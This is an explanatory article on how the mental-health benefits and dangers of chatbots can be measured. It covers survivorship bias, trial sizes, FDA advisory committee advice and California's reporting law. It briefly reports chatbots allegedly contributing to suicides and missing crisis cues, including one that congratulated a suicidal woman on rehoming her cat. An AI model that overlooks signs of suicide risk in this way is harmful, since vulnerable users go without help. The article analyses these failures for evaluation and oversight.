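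Only survivors can answer a survey, so the results can include users a chatbot saved but not those whose deaths it contributed to. Courts and newspapers have the opposite bias, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. Comparing the number of rescues with the number of lawsuits therefore doesn't show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

A randomised trial could in principle settle whether a chatbot prevents more suicides than it causes, but it would have to be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about:

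n = 8 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 720,000 people in each group to detect a chatbot reducing suicide deaths from 5 to 4 per 10,000 people within a year. Attempts are more common than deaths and easier to study. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% in the share of people who attempt suicide would take 36,000 per group. A company that already tests new versions on large numbers of users could run a trial that large, though it would have to find out what happened to them afterwards.

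### What regulators have asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, put the question of evidence to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025. It asked the committee to consider an imaginary product, a chatbot built on a large language model that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression for use at home. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the advice, much of which concerns the weaknesses of existing trials:

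- Waiting lists may not be suitable control groups.
- Participants should resemble the patients who would use the product in practice.
- The analysis should take account of adverse events and of false negatives, meaning cases in which the device misses something it should have detected.
- If a device is to diagnose and treat people without a doctor, independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period, and it may be important to show that the device does as well as one with human involvement.
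- After approval, makers should go on collecting data on symptoms and use.

The committee also wanted to know when a device misses cues that a human therapist would have recognised, which comes close to asking for evidence of competence as well as benefit. A trial that followed all of this advice would be far more informative than the existing ones, but the rule of three would still apply. Even if there were no serious failures among 3,000 participants, the result would not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is presumably why the committee emphasised monitoring after approval so strongly.

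A more basic limitation of the advice is the meeting's scope. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the opening that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. OpenAI's figures and the lawsuits against it concern those tools. A company that sells a general assistant and makes no claim to treat depression may never have to produce the evidence the committee described.

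As of December 2025, the FDA had not approved any generative AI tool for mental health, according to Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025). That month the agency announced a pilot programme called TEMPO, which covers digital devices, including some for mental health. It may allow selected makers to supply patients before full authorisation while they collect data on how the devices perform. This could provide the large samples that trials lack, provided that the makers look for missed crises as well as improved symptoms. Companies have also begun to study specifically how their tools respond to users in danger. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, implemented a procedure that screens a generative chatbot's users for suicide risk and refers those in danger to clinicians.

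California has gone further with companion chatbots. A law in force since January 2026 requires their operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and from July 2027 operators must report each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. These reports will give the public its first regular count, but only of the dangers that chatbots detected. If a chatbot got better at detecting hints of suicide, its operator would report more referrals and the chatbot might look more dangerous. The count would not include hints that a chatbot missed, for example if it congratulated a suicidal woman on finding a home for her cat.
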